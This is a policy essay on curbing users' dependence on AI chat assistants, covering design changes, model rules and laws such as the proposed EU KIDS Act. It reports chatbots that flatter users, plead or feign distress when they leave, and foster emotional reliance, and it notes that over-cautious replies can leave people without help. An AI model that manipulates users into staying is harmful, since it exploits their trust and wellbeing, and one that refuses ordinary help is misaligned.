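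Outside testers can reach very different conclusions from a company's own. In October 2026, the child-safety group Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT for Teens failed in five key areas and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

Anthropic tests for problems related to dependence. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes user wellbeing in Anthropic's standard safety tests, where results were mixed overall compared with the previous model. Anthropic's separate account of how it protects users focuses on suicide, self-harm and sycophancy. Sycophancy is relevant to dependence, but an honest model can still encourage someone to talk to it every night.

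A test that could block a release would need a pass mark set in advance, and preferably graders who don't work for the company. The main drawback is delay, since some good models would fail by chance. The test could also favor cold models. A model that answered every sad message with a helpline number would never encourage attachment, but it would be useless to someone who only wanted to complain about a family member.

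### A less friendly default

Companies could also make the assistant's default personality less like a friend's. This is one of the few changes that researchers have tested on people for weeks. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, colder versions made people less sad to stop using them and were just as helpful. A smaller change would probably have a smaller benefit.

Making an assistant less warm by default than adults would choose is mildly paternalistic if they can change the setting, and a company has to choose some default anyway. But the people who switch to a warmer personality may include those most likely to become dependent on it. A company could let them switch and then check how they are doing after a month. The objection to paternalism is much weaker for children. OpenAI trains its models not to engage in romantic role-play with users it believes are under 18, or to present themselves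 as a substitute for real relationships.

The objection about abrupt withdrawal is more serious. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that some users grieve when an update changes a companion's personality. A cooler personality may protect future users but hurt current ones.

A company could give new users the less warm version at once and let existing users keep the old one for some months, with plenty of warning before the change. Or it could reduce the warmth gradually, though if nobody announced the change, users might wonder what they had done wrong. Researchers have yet to compare these approaches. Sending sensitive conversations to a different model raises a similar problem, because an upset user may suddenly get replies in an unfamiliar voice.

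### Written rules on engagement

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. In October 2025, OpenAI made explicit in the Spec that a model should support and respect users' real-world relationships. The card for GPT-6 Astra has a stronger rule, which is that with users of any age, the model should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships".

Anthropic has a similar document for Claude, called a constitution. It says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is engaging. We go back to such a person because they do us good, not because we feel compelled to. The constitution accepts reliance that the user would endorse on reflection, so Claude needn't add a programming lesson when someone asks for code.

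That standard is sensible, and it covers both practical and emotional dependence. But the assistant usually can't tell what a user would endorse. A student with an essay due in the morning wants ChatGPT to write it, but may later wish it had refused. Asking whether she wants to learn how to write essays herself would help, as long as the assistant doesn't ask similar questions of people who obviously just want a letter translated.

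Developers can train models to follow rules of this kind, and testers can check whether they do. But the rules apply to the model's replies, so a company can follow them while pursuing targets that favour dependence. OpenAI said in August 2025 that its goal wasn't to hold people's attention and that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked. In the same announcement, it said that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful.

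Most people who return to a chat assistant every day do so because they find it useful, but someone who can't get through an evening without ChatGPT also returns daily. A company could tell the two groups apart by asking a sample of its daily users whether they would like to use it less. If that share rose along with the number of daily users, the growth would not be a good sign.

Time in the app is also an imperfect target because a drop could look like success even as users' practical dependence grows. OpenAI points out that ChatGPT can now book an appointment or summarise an inbox while the user is elsewhere. That reduces time in the product, which is presumably good for anyone who chats compulsively, but users could come to depend on ChatGPT more as they hand over more of their affairs.

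### Goodbyes, breaks and limits

The easiest product change is to let people leave. When a user says goodnight, the assistant can say goodnight back. Experiments by De Freitas and colleagues suggest that this would save about a minute each time. The effect on dependence may be small, but users would lose almost nothing.

The same principle applies to teasers and routine offers of more help mid-conversation. Without the offers, some new users would miss features they would like, but a company could describe those features once on a help page.

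Break reminders instead make people decide whether to continue. OpenAI has said it will keep adjusting when and how its reminders appear, but neither its August nor its October announcement reports whether people stop when they see one. The Center for Democracy and Technology's report noted that the pop-up's buttons make continuing the easier choice, so a fair test would require fixing the buttons first.

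The reminders may also miss many of the people they are meant to help. In the survey by Milton and colleagues, young adults who felt dependent opened chatbots more often than others did, but their typical session was not longer. Someone who asks ChatGPT about every small decision in two-minute sessions will never see a reminder triggered by a long session. Reminders might work better if they were triggered by how often a person opens the app in a day, or by use at three in the morning. A company should also check whether people who take a break return within ten minutes.

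A session limit goes further by ending the conversation and closing the app for some hours. It addresses the worry about constant availability more directly than any other change, but it also has the most serious drawbacks. Isolated users would lose the most, and the app could cut off a user in distress mid-sentence. Dependent users might feel anxious until the app reopened.

Usage limits for everyone are hard to justify on present evidence. As Dolan reports, the review of attachment and addiction concluded that people's involvement with chatbots spans a wide spectrum, and most people affected by a universal limit would have no problem that needed solving. A limit that users set for themselves is easier to defend. Someone could decide in the afternoon that the app should close at midnight, and make the setting impossible to change until morning. This respects the decision they made when their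 judgement was likely to be best. The app could still open for an emergency, although users would soon learn what counts as one and could use the exception to get around the limit.

Companies are also making product changes that could increase dependence. In August 2026, OpenAI announced unlimited text chats on its free plan and its cheaper Go plan, subject to safeguards against abuse. This gives more access to people who couldn't afford to pay for it, but it also removes message limits, one of the few things that interrupted long conversations. In September, OpenAI described a new product called dots as "always-on agents".

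### Hints before answers

The best-supported way to reduce practical dependence is to have the assistant ask for an attempt or offer a hint before giving the answer. Bastani and colleagues found that exam scores dropped among students who had practised with an ordinary chatbot, but students who had practised with a hint-giving tutor largely avoided that drop. There is no comparable evidence that the other suggested changes preserve people's abilities.

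Assistants that give hints instead of doing the task are less useful to people who just want it done. A nurse who wants her notes turned into a polite letter at the end of a shift doesn't want to be asked how she would begin. Hints are worthwhile when the person is trying to learn, or will later need the skill to check the assistant's work. A company can often tell whether hints are appropriate from the type of account, such as a school's, or by asking the user once and saving the answer.

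The extra time needn't be large. In the small study by Shen and Tamkin, programmers who asked only about concepts took two or three minutes longer than those who let the assistant write everything. But most people may leave an optional learning mode off, judging by the University of Maryland trial. A school that wants its students to get hints should therefore turn hints on for everyone and let students or teachers ask for an exception.

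OpenAI's plan for personal decisions applies the same idea outside education. When a user asks whether to leave a boyfriend, asking questions could give the user practice at making hard choices and make ChatGPT less likely to decide from one side of the story. A trial would be needed to show whether people actually get better at making decisions. This approach could also make ChatGPT evasive. Someone who describes being hit by a partner needs to be told clearly that this is dangerous, and a balanced list of pros and cons would be a terrible answer.

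### Pointing users to other people

An assistant that encourages people to talk to friends, family or professionals could avoid becoming their only source of support. OpenAI trains its models to do this, and its October figures show that they do it more often in difficult conversations, but not whether users then contact anyone.

The trials in which people texted a fellow student or talked to a stranger give some reason to think that talking to other people would help users. But the researchers in both cases supplied the other person, whereas an assistant that ends a reply by suggesting that users talk to someone leaves them to find that person themselves.

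Assistants might reduce dependence more by giving users practical help in connecting with other people. If a user mentions a friend they have lost touch with, the assistant could help write a short message and then stop. An app could also introduce willing users to one another, but it would have to protect them from people looking for someone lonely to exploit.

Advice to talk to friends can hurt people who have nobody to call. A widower who has just explained that his friends are dead may think the assistant wasn't listening or was politely dismissing him. A good reply would first respond to what he said, then suggest something he could do, such as joining a nearby bereavement group. If he declined, a good assistant would not repeat the suggestion for a while.

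### Limits on memory

Memory might deepen attachment by making people feel known, but the direct evidence is weak. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, memory had no detectable effect on most outcomes. The better reason to limit memory is that most models tested agreed inappropriately more often when they had a short profile of the user. One model barely changed, so better training may solve the problem without limiting memory.

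Removing memory altogether would make assistants much less useful, because people would have to keep repeating their job, their allergies and their children's names. A narrower limit on memory would keep practical facts but drop the record of the user's moods and quarrels unless the user asks to keep it.

Even that may miss dependence, which develops over many conversations and may not show in any single one. OpenAI has tested GPT-6 Astra on cases involving self-harm and violence with a safeguard called safety context, which combines warning signs from different conversations. A similar system might detect that someone has begun to consult ChatGPT about every meal. But the company would then be monitoring users' private lives, including those of many people who were only chatting. An assistant that stores less about past conversations protects privacy better, but it can't detect changes in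 how someone uses it.

### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

A notice that the user is talking to software might stop people from believing that the software loves them. Such a notice is cheap, honest and easy for an outsider to check. But it may do little to reduce dependence, since people can know what Replika is and still respond to it with real feeling, as Monti and colleagues did.

Reminders that a chatbot isn't human can backfire in at least two ways. Some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't gossip or be shocked, and the reminder encourages them to say more. Others turned to the chatbot because they had nobody else, and telling them at a low moment that nobody is there could make them feel more alone without giving them anyone else to turn to. Users may also stop noticing a reminder that appears every few hours, as they do with cookie banners.

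The argument is plausible, but it needs testing as much as the reminders do. A trial could assign users to get no reminder, a fixed notice, or a reminder that the assistant works into its reply when a user seems confused, then measure loneliness and separation distress in each group. An assistant should always answer truthfully when someone sincerely asks whether it is human, because honesty requires it even if the answer has no effect on dependence.

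### Pricing, and competitors who won't follow

How a company makes money affects which of these changes it can afford. An app that shows advertisements or sells extra messages earns more when people stay longer, while a flat subscription gives the company no direct reason to prolong a conversation. OpenAI argues that its goals match its users', because people who get real help will keep subscribing.

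But dependent customers also renew their subscriptions. Charging for each message would give users a reason to stop, but the people least able to stop would pay the most, and poorer users would be discouraged from asking for help they need. A more modest rule would be never to sell anything at an emotional moment. An app could still charge for a better model, but not for unlocking an affectionate message or saving a companion's memories. Researchers haven't tested whether any pricing scheme changes how many users become dependent.

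Companies can also object that a safer assistant will lose customers to a more flattering one. Nick Turley's October 2025 message to OpenAI staff shows that this pressure is real. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that the flattering assistant was the most popular of the three they tested.

The objection is much stronger against some changes than others. Attached users could well switch to a rival if the assistant became less warm, and a company that closed its app at midnight would almost certainly lose some users. But nearly half of the people in that experiment preferred an assistant that didn't flatter them, so the market for one is large. Schools have a reason to pay for a tutor that protects exam results. Users are also unlikely to cancel a subscription because the assistant says goodnight without trying to keep them talking.

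## Laws that treat dependence as a matter of design

A law could remove the worry about competitors by making every company change its product at once. Most chatbot rules have dealt with what the software writes, such as sexual content or encouragement of self-harm. Lawmakers in Europe, the United States and China have begun to regulate how companies design chatbots to relate to people.

*Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) gives an example of what content rules miss. A companion app tells a child that it remembers they were lonely yesterday, that it missed them and that it will always be there. No filter would block any of these messages, but after months of them the child may rely on the app at the expense of friends.

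### The EU KIDS Act

The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, published on 17 September 2026, is best known for limiting children's access to social media, but Article 14 covers chatbots that minors can use. Companies would have to avoid features and behaviours that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies".

Zarkos (2026) points out in *Article 14 of the Proposed EU KIDS Act* that the proposed law doesn't ban a human-like manner, an emotional tone or a feeling of closeness as such. A chatbot could comfort a teenager after a bad exam, as long as the way it did so wasn't likely to make the teenager dependent. The proposal is therefore narrower than Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, suggested when she said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, as reported in Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots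 IA trop amicaux*.

The duties apply to both companion apps and "general conversational chatbots", which should include ChatGPT. Covering both seems right, since most people who use AI for emotional support use a general assistant. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) also concludes that policymakers gain nothing by separating companion apps from other chatbots that people use for companionship.

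Article 14 also restricts memory. By default, a chatbot couldn't reuse what it had learned from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it, such as when a child mentioned suicidal thoughts the night before. But in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, memory had little effect on attachment, while friendliness had a clear effect. The Commission has written a precise rule for memory and a vague one for friendliness, although the evidence against friendliness is stronger.

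The proposal omits some causes and kinds of dependence. Roeingh notes that Article 14 doesn't expressly address training, so a company could keep rewarding its model for users' approval and try to correct the results later. The wording also covers only emotional dependence, so a chatbot that writes all of a pupil's essays wouldn't breach it.

The protection is for minors, but it could affect adults too. Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*, explains that the duties apply unless the company has established that the user is over 18. An adult who doesn't want to prove their age might therefore get the version meant for children.

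The proposed EU Kids Act would generally ban children under 13 from holding social media accounts, but would let them use chatbots only through parental tools. Galissaire (2026) questions this difference in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, using a survey of 970 French 11- to 17-year-olds and 1,138 parents. Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 16% regularly used companion apps, and only 32% of parents felt well enough supported to help their children with AI. Of the young people who used companion apps, 59% said they spent more time on them than they wanted, compared with 45% for general assistants. Galissaire warns against treating these answers as evidence of addiction.

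The EU KIDS Act is not yet law. The European Commission took comments on it until 26 November 2026 so that it could summarise them for the European Parliament and the Council, according to its *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*. Both bodies must agree on a text before the act can take effect.

### Laws that companies already have to follow

The table compares the proposal with laws that legislators and regulators have already adopted.

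| Law | Main rules related to dependence | Who is protected | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU KIDS Act, Article 14 | No simulated relationships likely to create emotional dependence; no memory by default | Minors | No, proposed |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | No manipulation or exploitation of vulnerability that causes significant harm | Everyone | Since February 2025 |
| New York's companion law | Notice that the companion isn't human, at the start and every three hours | Everyone | Since November 2025 |
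| California's SB 243 | Reminder every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human | Known minors | Since January 2026 |
| Washington's HB 2225 | No "manipulative engagement techniques" | Minors | From January 2027 |
| China's rules on human-like AI | No inducing of emotional dependence; reminder after two hours | Everyone, with extra rules for minors | Since July 2026 |

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act covers a chatbot that manipulates people into staying only if a regulator can show that the system uses a manipulative or deceptive technique, or exploits a vulnerability such as age. The regulator must also show that the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

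The ban's conditions fit a single disastrous decision better than dependence. Someone who becomes dependent may make hundreds of small decisions to stay for another few minutes, none of which does significant harm. BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), written by a Sciences Po law clinic with the European consumer organisation, finds that the ban is of limited use against companion apps because it is unclear which practices count as manipulative. Article 14 would avoid part of this difficulty because it targets the design and doesn't require proof of all the ban's conditions. For adults, Article 5 would remain the main AI-specific rule. Goutbeek (2026), a fellow at the European Policy Centre, considers existing EU rules insufficient and wants the Digital Fairness Act, a separate consumer law, to fill the gap.

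New York's and California's laws on companion chatbots mostly require companies to add notices and have procedures for users who mention suicide. Neither law requires companies to change a chatbot's flattering personality, and nobody has shown that the notices reduce dependence. An earlier draft of California's bill would also have required companies to take steps against rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, but legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. California defines a companion chatbot partly by whether it can meet a user's social needs, so the law may cover general assistants that their makers don't sell as friends.

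Washington's law comes much closer to regulating design. It bans techniques such as excessive praise meant to foster attachment, prompting a minor to return for companionship, and feigning distress when the minor tries to leave. An inspector could quickly check for the last of these with the method De Freitas and colleagues used to study goodbyes. Oregon's SB 1546, also due to take effect in January 2027, has similar protections for minors.

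China's rules go furthest for adults. The Cyberspace Administration of China's December 2025 draft barred companies from designing products with the goal of replacing users' social lives or inducing dependence. It also required companies to make leaving easy, assess how dependent users were, and intervene in serious cases. The final version bars companies from offering minors virtual partners or relatives. But a ban on certain design goals is easy to evade, because a company can say that it only wanted a pleasant product. The ban also misses assistants that encourage dependence without anyone intending it. Assessing each user's dependence would also mean monitoring private conversations.

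Members of the US Congress have proposed similar duties. Whitford (2026) reports that one House bill would make developers disable harmful features for minors and regularly assess whether their chatbots foster emotional dependence. The Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026) would require child safety by design and independent audits.

### Dependence as a product defect

American families have also sued chatbot companies under product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products. In many states, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk of harm. This test resembles the working test for a built-in tendency, because both compare the product with one the company could have built instead.

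The first major case concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with Character.AI chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google, alleging among other things that the chatbots' human-like design had drawn him into a harmful dependence. The defendants asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the chatbots' output was protected speech.

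In May 2025 the judge let most of Garcia's case go ahead. The judge treated Character.AI as a product where the claims concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed, and declined at that stage to hold that the output was speech. Garcia could then try to prove that the design was defective, but the judge had not found that it was. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the design was to blame.

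The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, are suing OpenAI. They allege that GPT-4o had features designed to foster dependence, including a memory for intimate details, human-like empathy, flattery, a push for further conversation and round-the-clock availability. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that Adam misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality* describes further lawsuits by families and the Social Media Victims Law Center, which allege that ChatGPT's design contributed directly to suicides.

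All these cases concern deaths, and the families allege that dependence contributed to them. Someone who is miserable without a chatbot, or can no longer write an essay without one, would find it much harder to show an injury that a court would compensate.

### What would count as proof

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, about 25% of people with a friendlier chatbot fitted the team's dependency profile, compared with 21% of those with a colder one. Even leaving aside how loose that profile is, whether this makes a friendly chatbot "likely to create" dependence depends on how one interprets that legal standard.

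If "likely" means that the typical user will probably become dependent, hardly any product would break the rule. If it means that the design makes dependence noticeably more likely than a feasible alternative would, some products may break it. The second reading is better, because a design that harms four extra people in every 100 can harm a great many people. But Zarkos notes that the proposal leaves open how companies and regulators should measure either likelihood or emotional dependency.

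An individual plaintiff would struggle to prove causation from these figures. About 21 of every 25 people who fit the profile after using the friendlier version would have fitted it anyway, so the chance that friendliness made the difference for any one of them is about 16%. Civil courts generally ask whether the product more probably than not caused the injury, which on statistics alone would require the design to at least double the risk. The same statistics might therefore justify regulating a feature without being enough for any single user to win damages, though transcripts and medical records can strengthen a particular case.

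Testing before release is feasible for common effects but not for rare ones. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual level of significance, a trial needs roughly this many people in each group:

people per group = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

Here p and q are the risks with the two designs. For risks of 25% and 21%, the formula gives about 1,700 people. In the earlier example of offers of help, dependence was much rarer, with risks of 0.6% and 0.5%, and the formula gives about 86,000. Few companies could recruit that many people and follow them for months before a launch, but a company with a billion weekly users could easily do it after the launch.

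Before launch, developers could measure something that appears sooner than dependence, such as sadness at the end of a week's conversations. Some drug trials similarly measure cholesterol instead of waiting for heart attacks. This works only if changes in the early measure predict changes in the later harm, and nobody has shown that four weeks of mild sadness predict dependence a year later.

Tests on children have produced even less evidence. Zarkos describes an experiment by Kim, Xie and Yang in which 284 pairs of adolescents and parents compared written chatbot replies. The adolescents rated a friend-like style higher for closeness and trust than a style that made it clearer that the chatbot was a machine. Those who preferred the friend-like style tended to report more stress and anxiety and poorer family relationships. The experiment shows that style affects first impressions, but not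 that anyone became dependent or that a chatbot caused the family problems. Tests on adults can't substitute for tests on children, and Roeingh points out that a design may affect a 10-year-old differently from a 17-year-old.

Assistants also change quickly, so a company may replace a model before a six-month trial of it ends. Regulators could instead test features that persist from model to model, such as a friendlier default or a memory of past conversations, and require a new trial only when a company substantially changes one of them.

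Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) argues for treating companion apps as a public health problem, and objects that regulators require proof of safety before sale for drugs but not for information technology. Drug regulation is a useful model partly because it continues after approval, when monitoring catches rarer side effects that trials miss. The KIDS Act would similarly require companies to assess risks before release and keep monitoring afterwards. However, it exempts micro and small enterprises from the later monitoring, which could leave out some companion apps.

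For a chatbot, the monitoring could include a trial that randomly assigns consenting adults to the old or new personality, with outside auditors checking the results after three and six months.

Some laws let a regulator act against a company that fails to deal with a foreseeable risk, without proving that its app made a particular child dependent. The Digital Services Act, for example, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to minors. In February 2026 the European Commission (2026) reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breached the Act. Galissaire lists the features involved as infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the recommender system.

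### The case against these laws

A broad definition can cover products that nobody was worried about. Frei, Kartheuser and Sparzynski write in *Leveling Up Regulation* that the proposed US CHAT Act defines companion chatbots so broadly that it could cover video game characters. They worry about the cost to game makers of complying with rules meant for AI companions. The lawyer Peter Caddock argues in Euronews' *The EU KIDS Act* (2026) that the KIDS Act raises a similar concern for companies whose services aren't aimed at children.

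A more serious objection is that companies may respond to a vague rule by barring some users. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill on children's chatbots, because he feared it could end up banning minors from using them entirely. The following month, under pressure from lawsuits and regulators, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters. The change probably protected some teenagers, but it also took a companion away from those who were already attached to one.

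Parental controls can also cut off teenagers who may have good reason to want a conversation their parents can't see or switch off, such as a 16-year-old who is being bullied, or who is gay and has hostile parents. Zarkos cites the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to argue that safeguards should reflect children's growing capacities, and that maximum parental control isn't always desirable. The Virginia report adds that scientific evidence on minors' use of chatbots is limited, so legislators don't know how many children they would be protecting or depriving of help.

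These objections count more against some rules than others. A teenager loses almost nothing if a chatbot is banned from pleading with them when they log off. But a rule that made the chatbot cold whenever the teenager was upset could do real harm, and so could one that led the company to close the account. Lawmakers could ban the pleading now, require companies to run trials of friendlier personalities, and then decide how much warmth to allow.
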